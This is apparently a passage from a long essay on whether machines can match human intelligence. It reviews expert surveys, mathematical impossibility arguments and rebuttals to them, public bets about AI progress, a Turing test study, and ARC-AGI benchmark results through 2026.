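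| 2026 | A panel of AI experts | Whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100 | No such option |

Each poll in the table measures "never" differently, so the figures of 41% in 2006, 25% in 2016 and almost nothing today can't be read as a trend. Only the three AI Impacts surveys asked similar people the same question, and they show expected dates getting closer.

Still, experts seem to have answered "never" more often when the question mentioned every aspect of intelligence or an intellect far beyond our own than when it described jobs. The step in Carlsmith's argument that depends on the possibility claim is also about what machines can do, so the low figure for jobs is more relevant, even though it comes from the sample with the most obvious bias.

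### Hinton and Hofstadter change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks for decades while most of the field thought they were a dead end. He never doubted that machines could match people. In May 2023, just after leaving Google, he told The New York Times that he used to think this was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but had changed his mind. He soon gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

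In interviews that spring, Hinton gave three reasons for changing his mind. A Google language model could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long regarded as a test of understanding. Language models also seemed to hold far more knowledge than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain, so he suspected that their method of learning was better than ours. Finally, thousands of copies of a model can each learn from different data and then combine the changes to their connections, which shares what they have learned much faster than people can by talking.

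The point about copies is the strongest, because it follows from how digital computers work. The comparison of connections is weaker, because the models were trained on far more text than any person could read. They may be better than people at storing facts but no better at learning from a few examples.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the 1979 book that introduced many AI researchers to the field. In it he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue proved him wrong in 1997. In a 2008 interview he said he supposed machines would eventually reach human intelligence, but was very glad this was still a long way off. Quick success would have made him fear "that our minds and souls were not deep". As late as June 2022, he described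 in The Economist how the language model GPT-3 confidently answered nonsense questions, such as one about the world record for walking across the English Channel.

About a year later, Hofstadter told a podcast interviewer that his beliefs were collapsing. He had assumed that machines were hundreds of years from rivaling people, and now thought they might soon make humanity look as insignificant as cockroaches look to us. He said he had been surprised by their progress in chess, Go, translation and fluent conversation. His reversal is striking because he had not wanted to believe it. Like Hinton, he had already accepted that such machines were possible, and changed his mind only about when they would arrive.

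Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did not change his view as they did. Barfield reports that in early 2025 LeCun still denied that making language models bigger would be enough to match human intelligence. His objection is practical, since he expects human-level machines to come from other methods. Bishop held the stronger view that computation could not produce understanding, and was still arguing for it in 2021, eight years after the survey.

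### The statement of May 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and more than 100 professors of AI, among them Hinton, Bengio and Russell. Chalmers and Kurzweil also signed, as did Scott Aaronson, whose essay *The Singularity Is Far* had rejected Kurzweil's timetable.

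Anyone who thought AI could never become very capable would find it hard to sign such a statement. But signers did not have to believe that extinction was likely or that AGI was near. Nor did they have to believe that machines would act on their own, since terrorists might also use AI to make weapons. A list of signatures also leaves out everyone who declined. The statement is therefore good evidence that worry about extinction had become respectable among experts, but poor evidence of how many shared it.

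In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines able to do every task would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. The median was also 5% in 2016, so the worry was already common among researchers before it became widely known. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%.

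### How much is expert opinion worth?

AI Impacts took more care than most pollsters to avoid attracting only enthusiasts. It offered $50 for taking part in 2023 and described the subject vaguely in its invitations. Only 15% of the people it reached replied, and researchers in industry and those with many citations were less likely to reply. The respondents knew a lot about building AI, but most had no special knowledge of when such machines might arrive, and only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about it.

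Expertise in AI also doesn't qualify anyone to judge every argument that machines cannot match minds. A survey of programmers would not settle whether Lucas's proof works, because that is a question for logicians. AI researchers are better placed to judge practical objections, because they know what current methods can do. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that they have no record of successful predictions about AGI.

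Experts do have a track record on smaller questions, and lately their forecasts have often been too cautious. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

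Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics about 20 years after it could write a best-selling novel. In another survey in 2025, a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These famous problems each carry a $1 million prize. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude produced a computer-checked proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

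## Do newer proofs show that machines will never match people?

The experts who underestimated AI in those surveys were mostly wrong about dates. A few academics make the bolder claim that mathematics rules out machines that match people, and have kept making it as AI systems improved. Their arguments do not rely on Gödel's theorem. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a mind. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, argues with five colleagues that training a machine to behave like a person would take an impossible amount of computing.

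### No model of a conversation

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, built their case on conversation:

1. No mathematical model can capture how people behave in conversation.
2. So no computer program can implement such a model.
3. A machine must be able to converse as people do to count as AGI.
4. So there can be no AGI.

They defended step 3 by going through the kinds of work a machine might do. A robot that only moves goods still has to understand a shouted warning, and a program that handles insurance claims has to understand the documents.

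For step 1, they named three "insurmountable hurdles". First, what a speaker says next depends on far more than the previous remark, and no known type of mathematical model fits such a process. Second, conversations vary as much as human culture does, so nobody could collect enough examples to train a machine. Third, people leave much of what they mean unsaid, so a record of their words is not enough to learn from.

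As evidence, Landgrebe and Smith pointed out that half a century of work, from ELIZA to Siri and Alexa, had produced "nothing close to dialogue emulation". They also set a clear standard, which was that a machine would have to talk about an open-ended variety of topics without the human having to make special efforts because it was a machine. Language models now do this for most people on most subjects, so at least one of the obstacles was smaller than it looked. The clearest example is the supposed shortage of data. Developers never collected more than a tiny fraction of all possible conversations, but the models still learned to hold new ones. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that no machine has mastered dialogue "in its full generality", though probably no person has either.

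### One gambler and many

Landgrebe and Smith widened the argument in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and defended it again on October 9, 2026, in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They divide the world into "logic systems", which behave in ways that equations can capture, and "complex systems". A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no fixed set of possible states. They class both the human brain and the world it deals with as complex systems.

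The formal part of their argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, one person who rolls a die 6,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll once each. Technically, a system is ergodic if it cannot be split into separate regions, each with nonzero probability, that it never leaves once inside.

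For a process that is not ergodic, they borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round:

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

But one player who keeps going will win about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical change per round is therefore

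√0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5%. Suppose that everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds. The expected wealth is then about $13,150, but a player who wins exactly half the time has 52 cents left, and about 86% of players end up with less than they started with. A few enormous winners pull up the average. Anyone who used that average to predict one player's future would get it badly wrong.

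Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning makes a similar mistake. Training adjusts a program until its average error on past examples is small. That is a good guide to its future errors only if the future cases come from the same source as the past ones. They write D₀ for the distribution of the training data and D₁ for what the machine meets later, and hold that where human intelligence is involved

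D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀

In words, the future always contains something the training data did not cover. A small error in training then gives no guarantee about performance.

That last statement is true, but the lack of a guarantee does not mean that a machine will fail. Nobody can guarantee that a doctor trained in Oslo will cope in Nairobi, but many such doctors do cope there.

Non-ergodicity also seems to be the wrong property to base the argument on. Peters's gamble is not ergodic, yet we can work out almost everything worth knowing about it with a few lines of arithmetic. Landgrebe and Smith recognize this problem and reply that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", which they say lack recurring patterns. Their argument then depends on the lack of patterns, but human behavior is full of patterns. They also count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems,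 yet engineers build bridges and forecasters predict tomorrow's weather with models that are incomplete but good enough. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such partial models work and describe language models as one example. So they need to explain why a partial model of human thought could never be good enough to do a person's job.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher who taught at the same university as Smith, reviewed the book's first edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023). He complains that the book makes its conclusion true almost by definition, because it describes a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough to predict. He adds that the specialists Landgrebe and Smith cite on complex systems disagree with them and write that "complex systems are algorithmic". He also notes that the book's wording changes between its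 evidence, that no *known* type of mathematical model fits the mind, and its conclusion, that none ever will. To reach that conclusion, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that nobody can invent a new type that fits.

### The reply from physics

People who think machines can match the mind sometimes offer theorems of their own. One is the universal approximation theorem, which mathematicians proved around 1989. It shows that a neural network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as anyone likes over a limited range of inputs, if that layer is large enough. If intelligent behavior is a function that turns situations into actions, some network can produce it.

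Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem proves that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. It also covers only a fixed function over a limited range, while new situations keep arising in life, and it assumes that there is a stable function to approximate. They are right that the theorem does not show that AGI is achievable.

A deeper reply uses the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. It holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. (Deutsch showed that the computer would have to be a quantum one.) The argument then runs:

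1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum physics, the formula U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) gives the change in an isolated system over a time t, where H describes the system's energy and ħ is a constant.
3. So a quantum computer could simulate a brain as accurately as anyone likes.

This argument resembles Chalmers's argument from brain emulation but is more abstract. Landgrebe and Smith hold a strict form of materialism, which they call "nomological monism", and say they never suggested that intelligence was anything but physical. They give three answers to the argument, none of which relies, as Penrose's would, on physics that no computer can simulate.

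**The principle is a conjecture.** Landgrebe and Smith think modern physics gives accurate models only of artificial or highly idealized settings. But for this to show that machines will never match people, the principle would have to fail for brains in particular, in a way that affects what people can do, and they give no example of such a failure.

**Nobody could fill in the formula.** Simulating a brain this way would mean specifying H and the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles and everything around them. Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can obtain a complex system's equations and starting state, not that the system would be uncomputable if someone did. This is their best answer, and it surely rules out copying a brain particle by particle. But it turns their argument into a practical objection, based on the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models, although they still present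 the conclusion as an impossibility that covers every future machine.

**AGI does not require predicting everything that will happen.** Even a perfect simulation of a human brain could not do that, since it would follow only one path through an unpredictable environment, as the original brain does. But if it received the same signals as the original, it would respond the same way, and so would cope with surprises about as well as a person. If that is not enough for general intelligence, people do not have it either.

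### Dr. Ingenia's impossible task

In *Will AI Succeed?*, an earlier draft for a debate book, Rapaport (2022) wrote that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of thinking is beyond computers. He compared the arguments against AI with Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will ever stop. Everyone in the field accepts that proof, but none of the arguments against AI is as widely accepted.

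Two years later, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offered a somewhat different kind of proof. They accept that thinking is computation and that a machine could therefore match the mind in principle, but they deny that anyone can build one in practice by learning from data. To illustrate the difference, they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who observed that flying pigs are also possible in principle. They are arguing against companies and researchers who call AGI inevitable and close.

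They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like machine and has every advantage:

- She can collect as many examples of human behavior as she likes, with no bias or error. Each one pairs a situation with something a person might do in it.
- She can use any method of learning, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- Somebody has guaranteed that a suitable program exists and will fit in her computer's memory.
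- The program only has to be slightly better than chance, and she only has to find it some of the time.

If B is the set of all possible behaviors and Bₛ the set of human-like ones in situation s, a program A succeeds when

probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here n is the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation, and ε(n) is a small margin that must not shrink faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². Suppose there are four possible behaviors, one of them human-like, and each situation takes 100 digits to describe. Chance is then 25%, and with a margin of 1/n², a program that was right 25.01% of the time would pass.

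Van Rooij and her colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and their "Ingenia Theorem" states that it is intractable. A problem is tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

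The proof works by showing that a fast solution to AI-by-Learning would also solve a problem that is already known to be intractable. That problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, is a puzzle about strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label that is itself 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts the label every time, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. It sounds easy, since the two cases are so far apart, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. The rest goes as follows:

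1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviors".
3. Run the method many times and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, the answer is "perfect". If not, the answer is "chance".
5. That would be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there is none. So Dr. Ingenia has no such method.

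Like most results of this type, the theorem assumes that certain hard problems have no fast solution. Nearly all computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human in casual use but goes wrong in an enormous number of situations. They add that building the mind one ability at a time would not help, because if engineers could build and join the parts quickly, they could build the whole quickly, which the theorem rules out.

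### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto replied within two months in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024). He finds the mistake in step 2. Dr. Ingenia wanted a method for learning from human behavior, but step 2 requires the same method to work on any data that a fast computer program could generate. Her method might do very well on people and fail on Hirahara's puzzles, in which case there is no contradiction.

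One could define AI-by-Learning so that the method has to handle all such data. The theorem would then be correct, but it would show only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Good encryption depends on this. A program can quickly produce scrambled messages that no learner can make sense of without the key.

Guerzhoy applies the proof to photographs to show that something must be wrong with it. The proof uses no facts about people, so "situation" can be replaced with "photograph" and "behavior" with "label". It would then show that no machine can learn to sort the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labeled images, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. By the same reasoning, even learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones would be intractable.

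The theorem shows that some data would defeat any learner, but it doesn't show that human behavior is data of that kind. A problem that is intractable in the worst case can still have easy cases. One example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" and "false" for each variable makes a logical formula true. SAT is intractable in general, on the usual assumptions, but a computer can solve it quickly if the formula is a list of conditions that each mention only two variables. So nobody can conclude that a particular formula is hard just because SAT is.

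Human behavior has a lot of structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and speakers mostly follow grammar. A learning method can use this structure if it starts with the right tendencies, called inductive biases. For example, the ImageNet network was built to look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, which suits photographs. Guerzhoy grants that nobody may ever find the right biases for AGI, but no one has proved that they can't be found.

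He also considers that van Rooij might repair the proof by arguing that some human behavior may be unlearnable, since people with pen and paper can carry out any procedure, including one that scrambles messages. He answers that the learning task becomes easier if the data include the person's written steps, and unnatural if they leave those steps out. A machine that could not guess the output of a secret code would also do no worse than people do.

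Van Rooij and her colleagues require that a fast program be able to generate the data, and Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has presented this limit as significant. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) give that view some support in *Samplability makes learning easier*. They constructed a learning task that needs an exponential number of examples if the data can come from anywhere, but a manageable number if a fast program must be able to generate them. Their result does not contradict the Ingenia Theorem, which already includes the limit, but it shows how much easier learning can become when the range of possible data narrows. Human behavior is a far narrower range than everything a fast program could generate.

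Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is achievable, and he agrees with van Rooij that nobody has proved it inevitable. The journal that published the theorem later accepted Guerzhoy's objection.

### Does a machine have to copy a person?

Landgrebe and Smith's argument that machines will never match people depends on their book's claim that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate "the human neurocognitive system" in software. Rapaport distinguishes emulation from simulation. A machine that emulates people must get its results the way people do, whereas one that simulates them only has to get the same results. Most AI researchers would be happy with simulation.

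He also doubts that the results have to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith ask that self-driving cars have the reliability that comes with mathematical proof. No human driver offers that, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be an improvement. People also differ widely in ability, so there is no single human standard to copy, and a machine only has to fall within the human range.

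The Ingenia Theorem sets a very low pass mark, far below a perfect copy, but it still measures how closely a machine resembles people rather than how good the machine is. A chess program that plays moves no grandmaster would consider scores badly on resemblance but still wins. Claude's proof about invariant subspaces was valuable because no person had done that before. So even a sound proof that machines can never be human-like would leave open the first step in Carlsmith's argument, which is about machines outperforming people.

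### Would the same arguments stop people from learning?

Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. They are materialists, so by their own account a physical object can do this. They believe a computer can't, because it needs a mathematical model and nobody can create a good enough one. But evolution produced brains without using equations, and training produces networks whose workings nobody designed. Landgrebe and Smith count a trained network as an implicit model, so they would have to show that no training process could ever produce a good enough one. On this point, their 2026 essay mostly reports what they think the human mind can do.

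Children are a problem for Van Rooij's argument. A child also learns human-like behavior from examples, but from far fewer and much worse ones than Dr. Ingenia has. If the theorem applied to every learner, children would fail. They presumably succeed because they are born with good inductive biases, meaning brains that suit the task. A defender can answer that the hard part was developing those biases, which evolution did, and that engineers have no fast way to find them.

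In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) extends that answer to the origin of people. The Earth is a physical system that produced talking animals. If no physical process can do that in a reasonable time, then either people emerged by an almost unbelievable fluke or the usual assumption about hard problems is false. Both are possible, and Shulman and Bostrom's point about rare planets allows for the fluke. But either is a lot to accept in order to keep an argument that began by granting that the mind is an ordinary computation.

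### What could count against them?

Landgrebe and Smith attack the benchmarks that AI companies cite, but say that a bad benchmark does not prove their own case. They claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI, and a faulty test concerns only today's machines. They predict that machines will fail if researchers keep testing them on new material that is hard to prepare them for, because machines cannot cope with sequences of text that were absent from their training.

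Within two months, AI systems had produced the proofs described earlier, which were not in anyone's training data. Landgrebe and Smith could say that mathematics is a logic system with fixed rules, so success there was always possible. That would fit their theory, but the prediction made no exception for mathematics. A fairer test for them would be a long negotiation or a robot working in a stranger's house. In the second edition of their book, they argue that such practical skills operate below consciousness, so nobody could ever supply the training data.

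It is harder to say what would count against van Rooij and colleagues. The theorem describes how the work grows as situations become more complex, so no success at any particular size can refute it. They do say that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. Yet language models predict the next word of human writing far more often than chance, even when the "situation" is a whole book. Van Rooij and her colleagues extend their conclusion to language by itself, and to reasoning and perception, so a defender could not easily dismiss this success by replying that writing is only a small part of what people do.

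They predict that rigorous tests will always expose the difference between machines and people. They write that anyone who finds a machine very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". Taken literally, this means that any test a machine passes must be faulty.

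## What happened to the critics' predictions about language models?

Unlike van Rooij, some critics of language models made predictions that were easy to check. They published the exact questions that the models got wrong, or bet money on what the models would be able to do by a given date. Several optimists and doomers did the same.

### Trophies on a table

In January 2020 Gary Marcus published some tests of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. He typed the start of a passage and let the model continue it. In one passage, someone put two trophies on a table and added another, and GPT-2 gave the total as "five trophies and I'm like, 'Well, I can live with that, right?'" In another, there were four plates with one cookie each, and it gave the total as 24 cookies. Marcus concluded that GPT-2 had learned from a vast amount of text without coming to understand who did what, where and when,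 and that researchers should consider other approaches.

GPT-3 came out later that year with about 100 times as many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis soon found new failures. They gave it a story in which a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

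In June 2022 Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, gave a newer version of GPT-3 the questions that GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 had failed. It got between five and seven of GPT-2's nine right, depending on how strictly he marked, and he gave it 4.5 out of six on the original GPT-3's. He thought this was part of a cycle in which a company shows off a new AI and a critic, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks that it fails and says they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the critic finds slightly harder ones.

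Alexander also bet a reader that image generators would soon stop making silly mistakes. Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus* lists two of Alexander's later posts, "I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months" and, from 2025, "Now I Really Won That AI Bet".

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to get any given question right, but he saw "zero qualitative change". Davis noticed that Alexander had retested only the questions that the older models got wrong, so he could not have seen whether the new model had become worse at others. This flaw is serious because these models choose their words partly at random. A model with an even chance of answering each question correctly would fix about half its old mistakes on a second try without having improved.

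GPT-4, released in 2023, answered all 15 of these questions correctly. A model with a 50% chance of getting each one right would do that about once in 33,000 attempts. The questions were online by then, so GPT-4 may have been trained on them, but it did just as well on a couple of reworded ones.

Marcus had offered to bet that he and Davis could still find plenty of mistakes within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find plenty. They disagreed about whether such mistakes revealed a permanent defect.

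### What four writers expected of bigger models

In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander pointed out that GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, but called that estimate "irresponsible" because nobody could make a proper one. If a network 1,000 times smaller than a brain could already reason a little, he saw no reason to rule out that a larger one would reason well. He also asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions, and the child scored 73%, compared with GPT-3's 63%. He argued that errors like these do not show that a machine lacks some essential part of the mind, since nobody thinks a five-year-old lacks one.

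Alexander then published five forecasts. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, answered with his own odds and accepted bets on the last two:

| Forecast | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 there will be a language model that Marcus admits is much better | 97% | Agreed |
| By 2030 a model will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Wording too vague |
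| The first AGI will descend from the kind of learning that produced GPT-3 | 90% | Wording too vague |
| It will do so without people deliberately adding a system for manipulating symbols | 66% | 20% |
| It will do so without any fundamental change of method | 40% | 10% |

Alexander himself thought AGI would more likely than not need some fundamental change. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) remarked that the two men's probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric did.

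Steven Pinker asked separately whether people think the way GPT-3 does and whether bigger models would keep making silly mistakes, two questions that the others tended to treat as one. He thought people do not think that way, partly because GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children talk fairly well after three years. He suspected that bigger models would keep making silly mistakes, but said that even if they didn't, this would not bring them closer to AGI, because he considered "general intelligence" a meaningless idea. He argued that engineers would produce "just better and better gadgets", since a system is intelligent only relative to a goal and an environment.

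Scott Aaronson replied with the example of a computer that simulates Einstein's brain a thousand times faster than the original ran. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. He thought anyone would call that superintelligent, whether or not they could define the word. Pinker answered that Einstein's genius did not extend beyond his own field, and that a faster physicist would still have to wait for experiments. Both points are sound, but a machine that could match a thousand Einsteins only at physics would still be much more than a gadget.

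Aaronson expected the argument to become clearer by the end of the decade. He proposed watching, among other things, for whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs, which they now can. In his 2026 letter to Pinker, Alexander also cites a study in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. The result doesn't show what the factor is, but it fits poorly with Pinker's view, because there is no particular reason to expect separate gadgets to improve together.

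Pinker's doubts about engineering have held up poorly. In 2022 he noted that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them. Millions of people now use its successors for such work. In 2023 he pointed out that AI systems could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. His claim that children learn language differently from language models is as strong as ever.

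Marcus's record is more mixed. He was wrong to treat GPT-2's failures as a sign that its successors would not get far. But he also said he would consider it a fundamental change if the language model became one component of a larger system, with a memory it could read from and write to. Today's best systems take notes, run programs and, in mathematics, submit their work to a proof checker that follows strict logical rules. Marcus can fairly say that these are not just bigger versions of GPT-3, though Alexander can fairly reply that all the ideas still come from a trained network. Neither can collect on the two bets until people agree that AGI exists.

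### Bets that are still open

Ray Kurzweil made the best-known bet in 2002 with Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test by the end of 2029. The loser's $20,000 goes to a charity that the winner chooses. Kurzweil (2002), in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, sets out the rules:

1. Three judges each hold typed conversations with one computer and three people, for two hours apiece. That makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 hours of conversation.
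2. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human.
3. Each judge also ranks all four from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three people.

In 2014 some newspapers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a teenage boy, had passed the Turing test. Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reports that Kurzweil declined to claim the money from his bet. Barnett (2020) posed the question *By 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing Test* on the forecasting site Metaculus, where in October 2025 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

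Marcus made a broader bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. An AI would have to:

- follow a new film and know when to laugh
- answer searching questions about a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing anything
- master almost any new video game within hours
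- write legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert
- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight of the tasks in their bet by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. At those odds, the bet made sense for Brundage only if he was more than about 91% sure of winning. Early forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

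The bet has a year left. The task about proofs looks much easier after the mathematical results of 2026. But Brundage wins only if AI fails no more than two tasks, so AI must manage at least one of the book, the screenplay and the Nobel-class discovery, each of which hardly any human could do. Marcus is therefore likely to win unless the judges are generous about what counts as a great discovery. His win would be weak evidence about whether machines can match an ordinary person.

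Doomers have bet too. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky in advance, and Yudkowsky must pay back more if people are still living on the Earth's surface on January 1, 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second bet on the same terms, in which Caplan gave Greg Colburn $250 and expects $500 back, adjusted for inflation. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk to bet on his claim that AGI would arrive by 2029, and he did not reply.

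### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran a Turing test close to the original design. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. The researchers had instructed the machine to act like a particular kind of person.

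In a Turing test, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time, compared with 23% for ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Turing had predicted that by about 2000 an interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right. Interrogators were right about GPT-4.5 only 27% of the time, far below Turing's 70%, though this result came 25 years later than he predicted.

A perfect imitation of a person would score 50%, because interrogators could only guess. A score of 73% means that they noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and the real people but took it as a sign that the machine was human. GPT-4.5 succeeded at the game, but partly by exploiting what people expect a stranger online to sound like.

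The result does not win Kurzweil's bet. A commenter on *AGI When?*, a page where people bet on the date of AGI, called it strong evidence that AI could soon pass a full Turing test, but noted that the page's criteria require a test of at least two hours. In two hours an expert judge could set puzzles, return to earlier answers and look for contradictions. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the result barely made the news.

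### Chollet's puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet wanted a test that nobody could pass just by having read a lot. In 2019 he published the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on a private set of these puzzles. For a harder sequel, ARC-AGI-2, the organizers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved.

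The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner a year later solved 91.25%. By then OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which was too large for the contest, had reached 98.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize leaderboard.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 small video games that come without instructions or a stated goal. People with no preparation solved all of them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. On each level, a machine that finishes gets

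(moves a person needed ÷ moves the machine needed)²

up to a maximum of 1. A machine that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 therefore scores 1%, not 10%. The "person" is the second-best of ten first-time players, so the standard is high. Someone who needed half as many moves again would score only 44%. The formula made the machines' early results look worse than a simple count of finished games would have, but it also made their later results more impressive.

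| 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of four tested | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with a different setup |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% with the different setup |

When GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, Alberto called the result both scandalously bad and scandalously good in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Alberto also said that the test would be finished by the end of the year if the trend continued, and it was.

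The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from different software around the same model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a standard setup that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and another that also preserves its earlier reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's rule that software made for the test is off limits but general settings available to every customer are fair. That seems reasonable, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, though critics could call the second setup a crutch. Software made for the test can produce misleading scores. With a hand-built strategy, the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the strategy's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

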